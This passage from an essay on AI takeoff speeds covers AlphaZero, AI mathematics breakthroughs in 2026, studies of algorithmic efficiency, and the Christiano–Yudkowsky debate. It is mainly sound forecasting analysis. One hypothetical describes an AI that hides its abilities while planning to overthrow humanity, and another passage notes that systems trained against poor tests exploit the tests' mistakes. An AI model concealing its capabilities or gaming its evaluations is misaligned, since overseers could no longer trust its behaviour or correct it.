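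The short training run still matters for the future. If a new method worked only at full scale, and no older system was already near human level, a laboratory could go from having nothing useful to having a superhuman system within a day. In board games, decades of work on other methods had already produced programs at the levels in between.

AlphaZero may also have been a jump from one superhuman level to a higher one. In chess the jump was small. At 47 points a year, a 100-point lead is about two years of progress, and the Stockfish it beat was already a year old. However, the many draws in top-level chess make rating differences look smaller. The 400-point gap in shogi would be more than eight years of progress at the chess rate, but shogi programs may have been improving faster, as they had only recently begun to beat human champions. Stockfish's developers later added a neural network,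 and Chessdom's *New record* reports that the program has reached 3,707 on a list that rates only computers.

The best evidence for a large jump is AlphaZero's generality. The same algorithm mastered three games, with only the rules and the amount of random exploration changed for each, although DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. AI Impacts doubts that anyone had put much effort into building one system to play several games, and if so, a jump would not be surprising. It adds that one jump among a great many lines of AI research would be little help in predicting where another will occur, but it has not investigated the case in detail. Researchers had held contests in general game playing since 2005, so the goal was not entirely neglected. But far more people were trying to build the strongest chess program, and AlphaZero was only modestly ahead in chess strength.

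### Fast and slow crossings

AI Impacts has measured the crossing in several other tasks. The table gives its figures for chess and Go, along with those for draughts, StarCraft (a strategy video game) and ImageNet (a test in which a program has to identify what a photograph shows).

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
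| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Most of these crossings were slow, which counts against the idea that human level is too narrow a target for AI to hit. But the tasks are not a fair sample, and the ranges differ in how much learning they cover. A person can learn the ImageNet categories in days or weeks, while a chess champion needs many years of practice, so it isn't surprising that AI crossed the ImageNet range faster. Most of the long crossings also began when computers were millions of times slower than today and few people worked on AI.

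Some breakthroughs don't cross a human range. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and no unaided person can work out the shape from the sequence of the chain. Biologists find it by experiment, which can take months or years. Since 1994, researchers have held a contest every two years in which programs predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. Predictions are scored from 0 to 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to an experimental result.

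On the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version raised it to 87 in 2020. Across all the proteins in the 2020 contest, its median score was 92. This shows that human researchers can make sudden, large advances in AI, even on a problem that scientists had worked on for fifty years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein shapes that experimenters had already found, and it matched their experiments cheaply, so it isn't evidence that such advances can carry AI past human ability.

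### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Mathematics is the closest thing to a test of how a general system passes human level. A chess program can only play chess, but most of the systems that now prove theorems are LLMs that can also write software and summarise contracts.

Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024. Specialised systems did better. In July 2024, two DeepMind programs together earned a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. One of them, AlphaProof, used AlphaZero's method to search for proofs in Lean, and some problems took it days. A year later, general LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores within the contest's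 time limit. Dozens of teenagers win gold each year, so the models were well within the human range.

AI models were weaker at research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult questions with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved only 13% of the hardest group in a single run. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. The model solved five, according to Harvey's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (2026).

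Then AI systems began to settle famous questions. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. It was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In July, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation at OpenAI's public prices.

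The Navier–Stokes result came five weeks later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a new model that had been in training only since 28 August. On 1 September, researchers assigned several major problems to groups of agents running on that model. They asked some groups for a proof and others for a disproof, and passed useful ideas between the groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes answer on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

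By 21 September the same model had resolved more than 100 open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company released 372 results. Each took an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) picked out a dozen and judged that any one of them could have been the result of the year in its area.

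### A proof about permanents

Anthropic announced a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI announced another later the same day. The problem concerns two ways of calculating a number from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the grid with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 = −2. The permanent adds the same products instead, so it is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. Mathematicians know a fast way to compute the determinant of a large grid, but researchers had suspected since the late 1970s that no fast way exists for the permanent.

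Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof sets a minimum number of additions and multiplications for computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid. This minimum grows like 2 to the power of (log *n*)^(4/3), up to a constant in the exponent. A method counts as fast here if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. No fixed power is enough, because *n*^*k* equals 2 to the power of *k* log *n*, and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*.

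The same question also shows how quickly AI was advancing. Mathematicians can write the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid as the determinant of a larger grid, and they wanted to know how much larger it has to be. Until the autumn, they had proved only that its width must grow at least as fast as *n*². One of OpenAI's October results raised this lower bound to *n*³, and the November proofs raised it beyond every fixed power of *n*.

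### Did AI overshoot the mathematicians?

In 2026, AI probably passed the best humans at proving clearly stated theorems. Aaronson wrote of "newly superhuman AI mathematicians" in *Every call* (2026), and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is further evidence. AI went from an Olympiad gold medal to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 14 months. By comparison, at their average rate of progress, chess computers needed about 16 years to go from a typical professional's rating of 2,200 to Rybka's 2,902.

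So AI moved through the human range in mathematics very quickly, but it did not overshoot. Models reached the level of a schoolchild, then a gifted teenager, then a working researcher before they surpassed the best mathematicians, and people used them at each stage. In 2025, one solver of Erdős problems still thought he was better at mathematics than AI, according to Quanta Magazine.

AI has also not fully passed human level in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on a technique developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many well-behaved layers into a fluid flow that blows up, but the outside force in their solution was not smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. OpenAI's agents found a way to make it smooth. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes,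 sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Some theorems may also be far beyond both people and machines. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP, the more famous relative of VP ≠ VNP, in his lifetime.

It is harder to tell whether one new method or many accumulated changes produced the rise. OpenAI described a "step change" in the model it began training in August, but did not explain what caused it. A single new idea may be part of the answer, but OpenAI's earlier models and Anthropic's Claude had already settled well-known conjectures by August, and the two companies published proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the techniques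 in the two papers look similar. That would be a strange coincidence if the rise depended on one company's secret.

The progress also had many known ingredients. The systems had broad knowledge from pretraining and learned to reason by reinforcement learning. They could run code, check proofs in Lean and divide work among agents. Computation also made a large difference. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the Navier–Stokes effort cost several million dollars, more than a thousand times as much as finding the ten August solutions. On present evidence, progress in mathematics looks more like steady improvement that crossed one threshold after another than like AlphaGo's leap.

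### What games and mathematics have in common

AlphaZero could improve so quickly because a computer can play a whole board game in seconds, and the game's exact rules alone determine who won.

Mathematics also has exact rules, and it has become much easier to write proofs that Lean can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. People still need to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove.

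Scores in mathematics are clear but less helpful than in games. Every game ends in a result, so even a player who moves at random finds out which moves did better. A proof that fails at the last step may earn the same score as nonsense. Practice takes fairly few resources, but there is no opponent to keep it at the right level of difficulty, so somebody has to supply problems that are neither too easy nor impossibly hard. A proof checker also doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting, which may be why AI has advanced faster at answering questions than at choosing them.

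Running a company is different in all these respects. The rules include the reactions of customers and competitors, which change over time and can't be written down in full. An attempt may take years and cost millions of dollars, so a system can't learn by founding ten million companies. Profit is a kind of score, but it arrives late and depends partly on luck. Many other kinds of work fall in between. For example, software developers can run automatic tests, but the tests may not cover what the customer wanted.

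If a breakthrough let AI learn as much from one attempt as a person does, the time and money that practice takes would be less of an obstacle. But the breakthrough would not provide a clear score, so the AI would still have to judge for itself, as people do, whether a plan that had not yet succeeded was bad or needed another year.

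## Does AI advance by breakthroughs or by small steps?

Companies have not published enough to show why AI improved at mathematics, but there is better evidence about how developers learned to train language models with less computation. Most of the measured gain in efficiency seems to come from one idea, the transformer. That gain took years to appear because the transformer's advantage grew as developers used more computation.

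### Measuring better algorithms

Researchers usually measure an improvement in method by the computation it saves. If an old method needs 900 units of training computation to reach a certain score and a new one needs 300, the new method has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 3. Multiplying a system's actual computation by this gain gives its effective compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated these gains using data from 2012 to 2023 on how about 230 models scored on standard tests of text prediction. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and added a term that lets the same model size and amount of text count for more each year. In their preferred version of this modified law, the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of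 about 2.7-fold a year, often rounded to threefold.

At about this rate, progress from 2014 to 2023 would add up to a 22,000-fold gain. Actual computation grew about a millionfold in the same period. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, so the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation.

They also estimated that the transformer alone gave about a 7-fold gain, equal to nearly two years of progress, with a plausible range of 3-fold to 46-fold. But their main formula assumes a steady rate of improvement, so the average halving time of eight months can't show whether progress came in small steps or a few leaps.

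### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, then ran ablations, swapping its modern parts for older ones and measuring how much more computation it needed.

Most of the parts made little difference. Newer schedules for adjusting the speed of learning gave a gain of less than 1.05-fold, and a newer formula for each artificial neuron's output gave 1.17-fold. A better way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold. The largest gains, about 1.87-fold each, came from a newer training procedure and from a change in how the network keeps its internal signals within a workable range.

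Four of the changes together also gave only a 1.33-fold gain, although multiplying their separate gains predicts 3.43-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't fit the engine, so a mechanic who tested parts this way would overrate each modern part.

At this small scale, a modern transformer was only 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from other papers that innovations they had not tested multiplied efficiency by less than another factor of 10. The total gain was less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

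They found most of the missing gain by training transformers and LSTMs of various sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. In a revised version of the paper, these curves describe the two kinds of model:

transformer: error = 1.9 + 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: error = 1.9 + 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid. Setting the two errors equal gives the computation that an LSTM needs to match a given transformer. The ratio of the LSTM's computation to the transformer's grows as the transformer's *C* to the power of 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation multiplies the ratio by about 2.4. The LSTM needs about 6 times as much computation as a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, 90 times as much at 10¹⁸ and nearly 8,000 times as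 much at 10²³.

The other innovation that mattered more at larger scales came in 2022, when developers corrected their practice of making models too large and training them on too little text. In the paper's original version, all the innovations together produce a 21,400-fold gain by 2025. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 846-fold and the 2022 correction for nearly tenfold. Together, these two make up 91% of the progress, counted in doublings.

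These totals are uncertain. They depend on extending the LSTM curves to about 10²³ operations, though the experiments stopped below 10¹⁷. The original version of the paper estimated a gain of 6,930-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.23-fold a year, while the revision estimated 3,360-fold. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the revised total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so the comparison may understate how well LSTMs can perform. But in all the variations that Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain.

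### A sudden idea with a gradual payoff

These results support the view that a few large ideas matter far more than the rest. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from a separate set of small experiments. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. He estimates that perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain came from ideas that need a lot of computation, nearly all of them the transformer and its derivatives.

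Even so, the transformer did not immediately make AI thousands of times more efficient. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* extrapolates that the transformer's advantage was about 91-fold at the scale of 2017, when Google researchers introduced it. If developers had used only 10¹⁸ operations ever since, all the innovations up to 2025 would have made AI 155 times more efficient instead of 21,400 times. Most of the gain that seemed to come from a steady flow of new algorithms came from developers using more computation on an algorithm they already had.

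Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the transformer was *N* times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10*N* times as efficient at 2025 scale. Even if nobody had improved the algorithm in between, the method that Ho and colleagues used would have recorded a tenfold algorithmic gain.

The payoff was gradual partly because researchers found the transformer early, when training runs were small. If they had found it only once a laboratory could train a model with 10²³ operations, the fitted curves imply that the gain would have been nearly 8,000-fold at once. Forethought similarly argues that a future idea that would bring a threefold gain today might bring a hundredfold gain if it were found later, when computers were larger. Companies already have the data centres, which is a reason to expect a larger jump from the next paradigm than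 from the last one.

But large computers also make such ideas easier to notice. Forethought notes that in 2026 even a badly built transformer might perform a hundred times better than an LSTM, so researchers would need little skill to see its advantage. A method with an enormous advantage at today's scale could probably stay undiscovered only if hardly anyone had tried anything like it with much computation. That is possible because nearly all the money goes to transformers.

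The new method might also need more computation than anyone has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a leap in algorithms brings only limited gains until developers have enough training compute. A laboratory could get most of the benefit in its first large training run if the method's advantage begins well below today's scale. If it begins above that scale, developers would have to wait for new data centres, as they did after 2017.

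### The rest of the progress

Apart from the transformer, progress in language models looks much more gradual. Byrnes divides it into five kinds: changes to the core learning algorithm, ways of handling longer texts, optimisation for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reasoning whose effect is hard to express as a saving in computation. He estimates that the core algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, which works out at about 30% a year. Optimisation for hardware might make a careless first version 20 times faster, but the gains are limited because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.

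As a rough check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that the reduction might be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisation and 8-fold from better data (6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600). This breakdown is a guess, but it shows how several modest improvements can look like a single enormous one.

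Better data may be the largest of these. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that it has mattered far more than most recent changes to the algorithms. The essay *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested this directly. It took a publicly documented way of building a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Newer text gave a 12-fold gain, and newer ways of building models gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together the two improved efficiency by about 1.57-fold a year.

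The paper suggests that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. It also suggests that work on models was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, since training tends to break down as models grow. If so, even the small improvements were partly a way to get gains that the transformer had made possible.

Anson Ho, who helped lead the 2024 study, now thinks that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both explain a large part of the measured progress. In a guide for Epoch AI, he estimates that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with a likely range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He finds it hard to believe one implication of his estimate, that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and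 has a fairly similar design.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives higher estimates still, with gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the data are averaged. These figures measure how quickly models trained with less computation catch up with what models trained with more could already do. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an example in Epoch AI's guide, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training computation. Distillation requires the larger model to exist first, so a high rate of catching up is poor evidence that the best systems are about to improve sharply.

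In the rest of AI, new records have come in clusters separated by long gaps. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, found this pattern in data on 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks and in eight other fields, such as superconductors and Formula 1. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

That pattern doesn't require frequent breakthroughs. Yin and Wang reproduce it with a model in which people sometimes start from scratch but otherwise improve the best existing solution one component at a time. Most of the records in the model come from these small improvements. However, the study measures how often someone sets a record, not how large the improvement is, so it can't show how common very large jumps are.

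### Training models to reason

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Forethought thinks this method has probably produced the largest single jump in AI performance of the last few years.

The techniques were already known. DeepMind had used reinforcement learning in AlphaGo and AlphaZero years earlier, and language models could already write out their reasoning when a user asked. But anyone who had extended the trend of earlier language models would have underestimated the models that followed.

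Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how large an advance reasoning models were. It uses the rate at which the scores of OpenAI's earlier models rose with computation to estimate how much more GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and models, the estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold, with a central value of about tenfold. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more computation to train.

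Part of this gain came from spending more computation on each answer. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the training and the longer thinking seem to have contributed about equally. The gain was largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement, and models barely got better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction.

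Progress afterwards was also faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. On three of the measures, the best fit used separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so it isn't certain that there was a sudden jump.

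Reasoning was therefore a breakthrough whose benefits, like the transformer's, came gradually. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same model, GPT-4o, and all its gains over 18 months came from the later stages of training. The first reasoning models were a clear advance, but most of the improvement came as OpenAI applied more computation to the method.

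### How large is a thousandfold jump?

The size of a jump in years of earlier progress depends on how fast the field was already moving:

years of progress = log(gain) ÷ log(yearly gain)

If progress is threefold a year, a thousandfold gain equals about 6.3 years of progress (log 1000 ÷ log 3). That is less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. The result depends a good deal on the assumed rate.

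| What the rate covers | Yearly gain | Tenfold jump, in years | Thousandfold jump, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core algorithms since 2018, without the transformer | 1.3 | 8.8 | 26.3 |
| Better data and models, at small scale | 1.57 | 5.1 | 15.3 |
| Innovations from 2012 to 2023, including the transformer | 2.23 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Language modelling from 2012 to 2023, rounded | 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| All stages of training, Ho's best guess | 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
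| Catching up with older models, highest estimate | 60 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The faster rates already include the effects of earlier breakthroughs such as the transformer, so another advance of the same size looks ordinary beside them. It looks like a break with the past when compared with the small improvements that researchers make between breakthroughs. At threefold a year, the transformer's 91-fold advantage at the scale of 2017 was worth about four years of progress, but at Byrnes's 1.3-fold a year it was worth about seventeen.

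A large discontinuity, of a hundred years or more, is impossible on this measure. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At a rate of threefold a year, even a method that reached the same result in a single operation would be only about 54 years ahead. The lack of a large discontinuity in AI would therefore be little evidence about whether AI could overshoot human level.

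Whether a breakthrough could carry AI past human level depends more on how much it raises ability than on how many years of progress it equals. Redwood Research roughly estimates that each tenfold gain adds 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. By that estimate, the reasoning breakthrough added a little over one standard deviation. The transformer added about one using Ho and colleagues' estimate of its gain, or a little over two if its advantage in 2017 was 91-fold. Neither advance would have carried AI across the whole human range, which is about six standard deviations wide.

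This arithmetic assumes, perhaps wrongly, that enough extra computation would let the old method match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues note that when an old method stops improving, no finite amount of computation can make up the difference, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning already lets models complete some tasks that earlier models could not complete however long they ran. Continual learning could be a clearer case, since a model with frozen parameters cannot go on learning after training, however much computation the training used.

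Researchers would then have to measure the jump by the work a system can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months for the best models. A thousandfold jump in task length is about ten doublings, or three to six years of progress at that rate, so it would still fall short of a moderate discontinuity. But it would take AI from tasks that fill one working day to tasks that fill about four years.

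## Would a weaker version come first and give warning?

Superintelligence would be easier to prepare for if a weaker system of the same kind came first. People could test it, see what went wrong and pass laws before a stronger one arrived. The best-known argument that this will happen is in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and that the earlier AI will already transform the world.

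Christiano turned this into a prediction about the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would have to rise from about 3% a year to about 19%, and stay there for four years, before the most extreme changes began. He calls this a slow takeoff, although the world economy has never grown nearly that fast.

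### Why large gains should be rare

Christiano's argument relies on competition. Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to train a system powerful enough to take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have raised $5 billion to train a system that made enormous profits, and probably would have. For the same reason, developers will accept expensive, slow systems to get generality early, so the first general systems will be weak.

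In an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over whether AI's history fits this pattern. Christiano thinks large jumps happen in fields where few people have tried hard. By his account, AlphaGo jumped ahead because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and even then the jump was equal to only a few years of progress. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump in chess strength over time. AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish was equal to about two years of progress, which suggests the jump was small.

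A new method could still overtake an old one by improving faster. Christiano accepts this, but he bets that people will adopt the new method while it is still slightly worse than the old one. If the old method improves threefold a year and the new one tenfold, but the new one starts out a hundred times worse, it catches up after log 100 ÷ log(10/3), or about 3.8 years. A year later, it is only 3.3 times ahead. Progress speeds up without a jump, and anyone tracking both methods has more than three years' notice.

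The example assumes that somebody builds the new method while it is still a hundred times worse. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano said that the size of a jump depends on whether developers build the first version before or after the point where it would be a very big deal. He thinks they usually build it somewhat before. But Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff, rather than a gradual one, about a one-in-three chance.

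### Precursors that nobody notices

Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that every invention has precursors, but he doesn't think their effects are proportionate to how many of the necessary ideas they contain. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the finished system's ability. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane were not working aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Similarly, no one released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

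His sharpest example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a single neutron produces a total of about 1,000 before the reaction dies out. If each leads to 1.001, the number grows about 2.7-fold every thousand generations until something stops it. Because the neutrons it produces keep the reaction going, it is a better model of AI that improves itself than of a human breakthrough, for which the aeroplane is a closer model.

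Smooth progress can also take people by surprise. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A year's rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, but a year's rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

Yudkowsky also thinks regulation would limit the visible effect of weaker systems. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if approval takes years, and self-driving cars can't raise economic output until governments allow them on the road. A capable AI might also hide its abilities. Alexander describes an AI with an IQ of 200 that wants to overthrow humanity but expects to need an IQ of 800 to succeed. Its best plan would be to seem harmless until it reached that level.

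Events since 2021 favour Christiano's picture of the industry. He expected annual spending on AI research to rise from about $10 billion to perhaps trillions, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Christiano also guessed that coding assistants would at first earn less than $10 million a year and then double their revenue annually. He badly underestimated their growth, since they now earn billions, but that growth came through a long series of better models. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, both men expected fairly ordinary progress until shortly before superintelligence, so several years of it is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

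Yudkowsky and Christiano's most useful disagreement is about where investment goes. Yudkowsky thinks advances often come from areas with too little investment for several groups to be trying the same thing. For example, the world spent far more on ships and trains than the Wright brothers spent on aeroplanes. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for valuable ideas that people could discover but hardly anyone is looking for. Christiano thinks no such secret can remain on the path to superintelligence by the time AI is close to it. A comment under *continuing the takeoffs debate* frames the question as whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

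If the breakthrough is a change to LLMs, a weaker version would probably come first and give warning, because thousands of researchers are looking for such changes and a laboratory that found a large improvement would use it within months. The argument is much weaker for a method unlike LLMs, because it depends on how much people spend on ideas close to the right one, and nearly all the money goes to transformers. Spending a trillion dollars on transformers does not guarantee that anybody has tried a different method at even a tenth of its eventual size.

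Even if a weaker version existed, its developers might not release it, for several reasons Byrnes gives in *Foom & Doom 1*. An engineer who could spend a month turning the current system into a product could instead spend that month making it far better. If the method needs little computation, the developers don't need early revenue to pay for chips. They may also have safety concerns, or want time to study what they have made. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to arrive while its developers are still testing, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's.

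### What could hold AI near human level?

Byrnes challenges people who expect gradual progress to name a bottleneck that would keep a new kind of AI below superintelligence for years after it became impressive. An obvious answer is that developers will use speed, size and many copies early to make up for other weaknesses, so these advantages won't arrive all at once when AI reaches human level. Byrnes replies that this could be true of any one ingredient but not of all of them. Something has to be the slowest to improve, and he can't see what it would be.

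Long experiments could slow the rise to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a digital researcher working at superhuman speed has to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. If getting from a useful assistant to superintelligence took ten rounds of improvement, each with a 90-day training run, it would take about two and a half years. With the two-week runs that Byrnes expects, it would take less than five months. Waiting for results would slow progress at every level, but there is no reason to expect it to slow progress more near human level.

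A shortage of computation could hold AI there for longer, because first versions are usually inefficient. Suppose the first human-level system of a new kind fills a data centre and does the work of one person. Scientists would be astonished, but employers would have almost no use for it. If effective compute then grew tenfold a year, its owner could run a thousand such workers three years later. This would be a good reply to Byrnes, because the system would be impressive long before it was superhuman. He rejects this reply because he thinks the brain's algorithm needs very little computation, which is one of the least certain parts of his case. If he is wrong, the early versions would also be hard to hide, since each would need a building full of chips.

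A related limit is how quickly the chips in a large machine can exchange data. Genewein and colleagues note that as models grow, moving the data can take more time than the calculations do. Designing new chips and connections to fix this could take years. But this limits how large a machine can usefully be, so it would stop AI at human level only if human ability happened to require about the largest machine that engineers could build.

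Research may also get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. That increase was spread over half a century, so it is an example of research getting gradually harder rather than coming to a stop. A new paradigm might also start with a fresh supply of easy ideas.

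A lack of reliable feedback fits Byrnes's description best. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem. To improve a general system, developers need tests that are quick and detailed, cover general intelligence and still work when the system is better than any person. They can compare its work with that of experts only up to human level, and beyond that people can't check the work fast enough. Training against a poor test can also make a system good at exploiting the test's mistakes. Automatic tests mostly miss behaviour that their designers did not expect, and a system under strong pressure to succeed will often behave in such ways.

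Developers could test for superhuman intelligence by having AI systems compete with each other, or by having one system set problems for another to solve. They could also judge a system by its contribution to open-ended work such as science, but scientific success is rare, so the feedback is slow and noisy. Genewein and colleagues consider a general test of superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem.

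This could keep a system's judgement near human level in fields such as politics or business strategy, where nobody can quickly tell a superhuman plan from a good one. It would limit speed and numbers less. A million copies of a very good engineer, each working ten times as fast as a person, would not need a superhuman examiner. People also surpass their teachers. Newton had no one more capable to check his work, but he could still tell that some of his ideas explained the planets' motion better than others. A system that learned from evidence as well as he did would have less need of a test written by its developers.

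The remaining candidate is the physical world. Genewein and colleagues argue that if AI has to form new concepts from experience, it may progress only as fast as experiments allow. But human scientists have to wait for experiments too, and a superintelligence could choose better experiments than any human and learn more from each. Waiting would therefore slow AI's progress in experimental fields without stopping it at human level.

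### What observers could look for

A powerful new method might appear first in small experiments. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano asked whether the curves that relate a model's errors to its size would look unusual as AI approached what Yudkowsky calls the core of generality. Yudkowsky asked in return whether transformers had made those curves jump. Christiano thought they had not, and that transformers had helped, but not hugely compared with making models larger.

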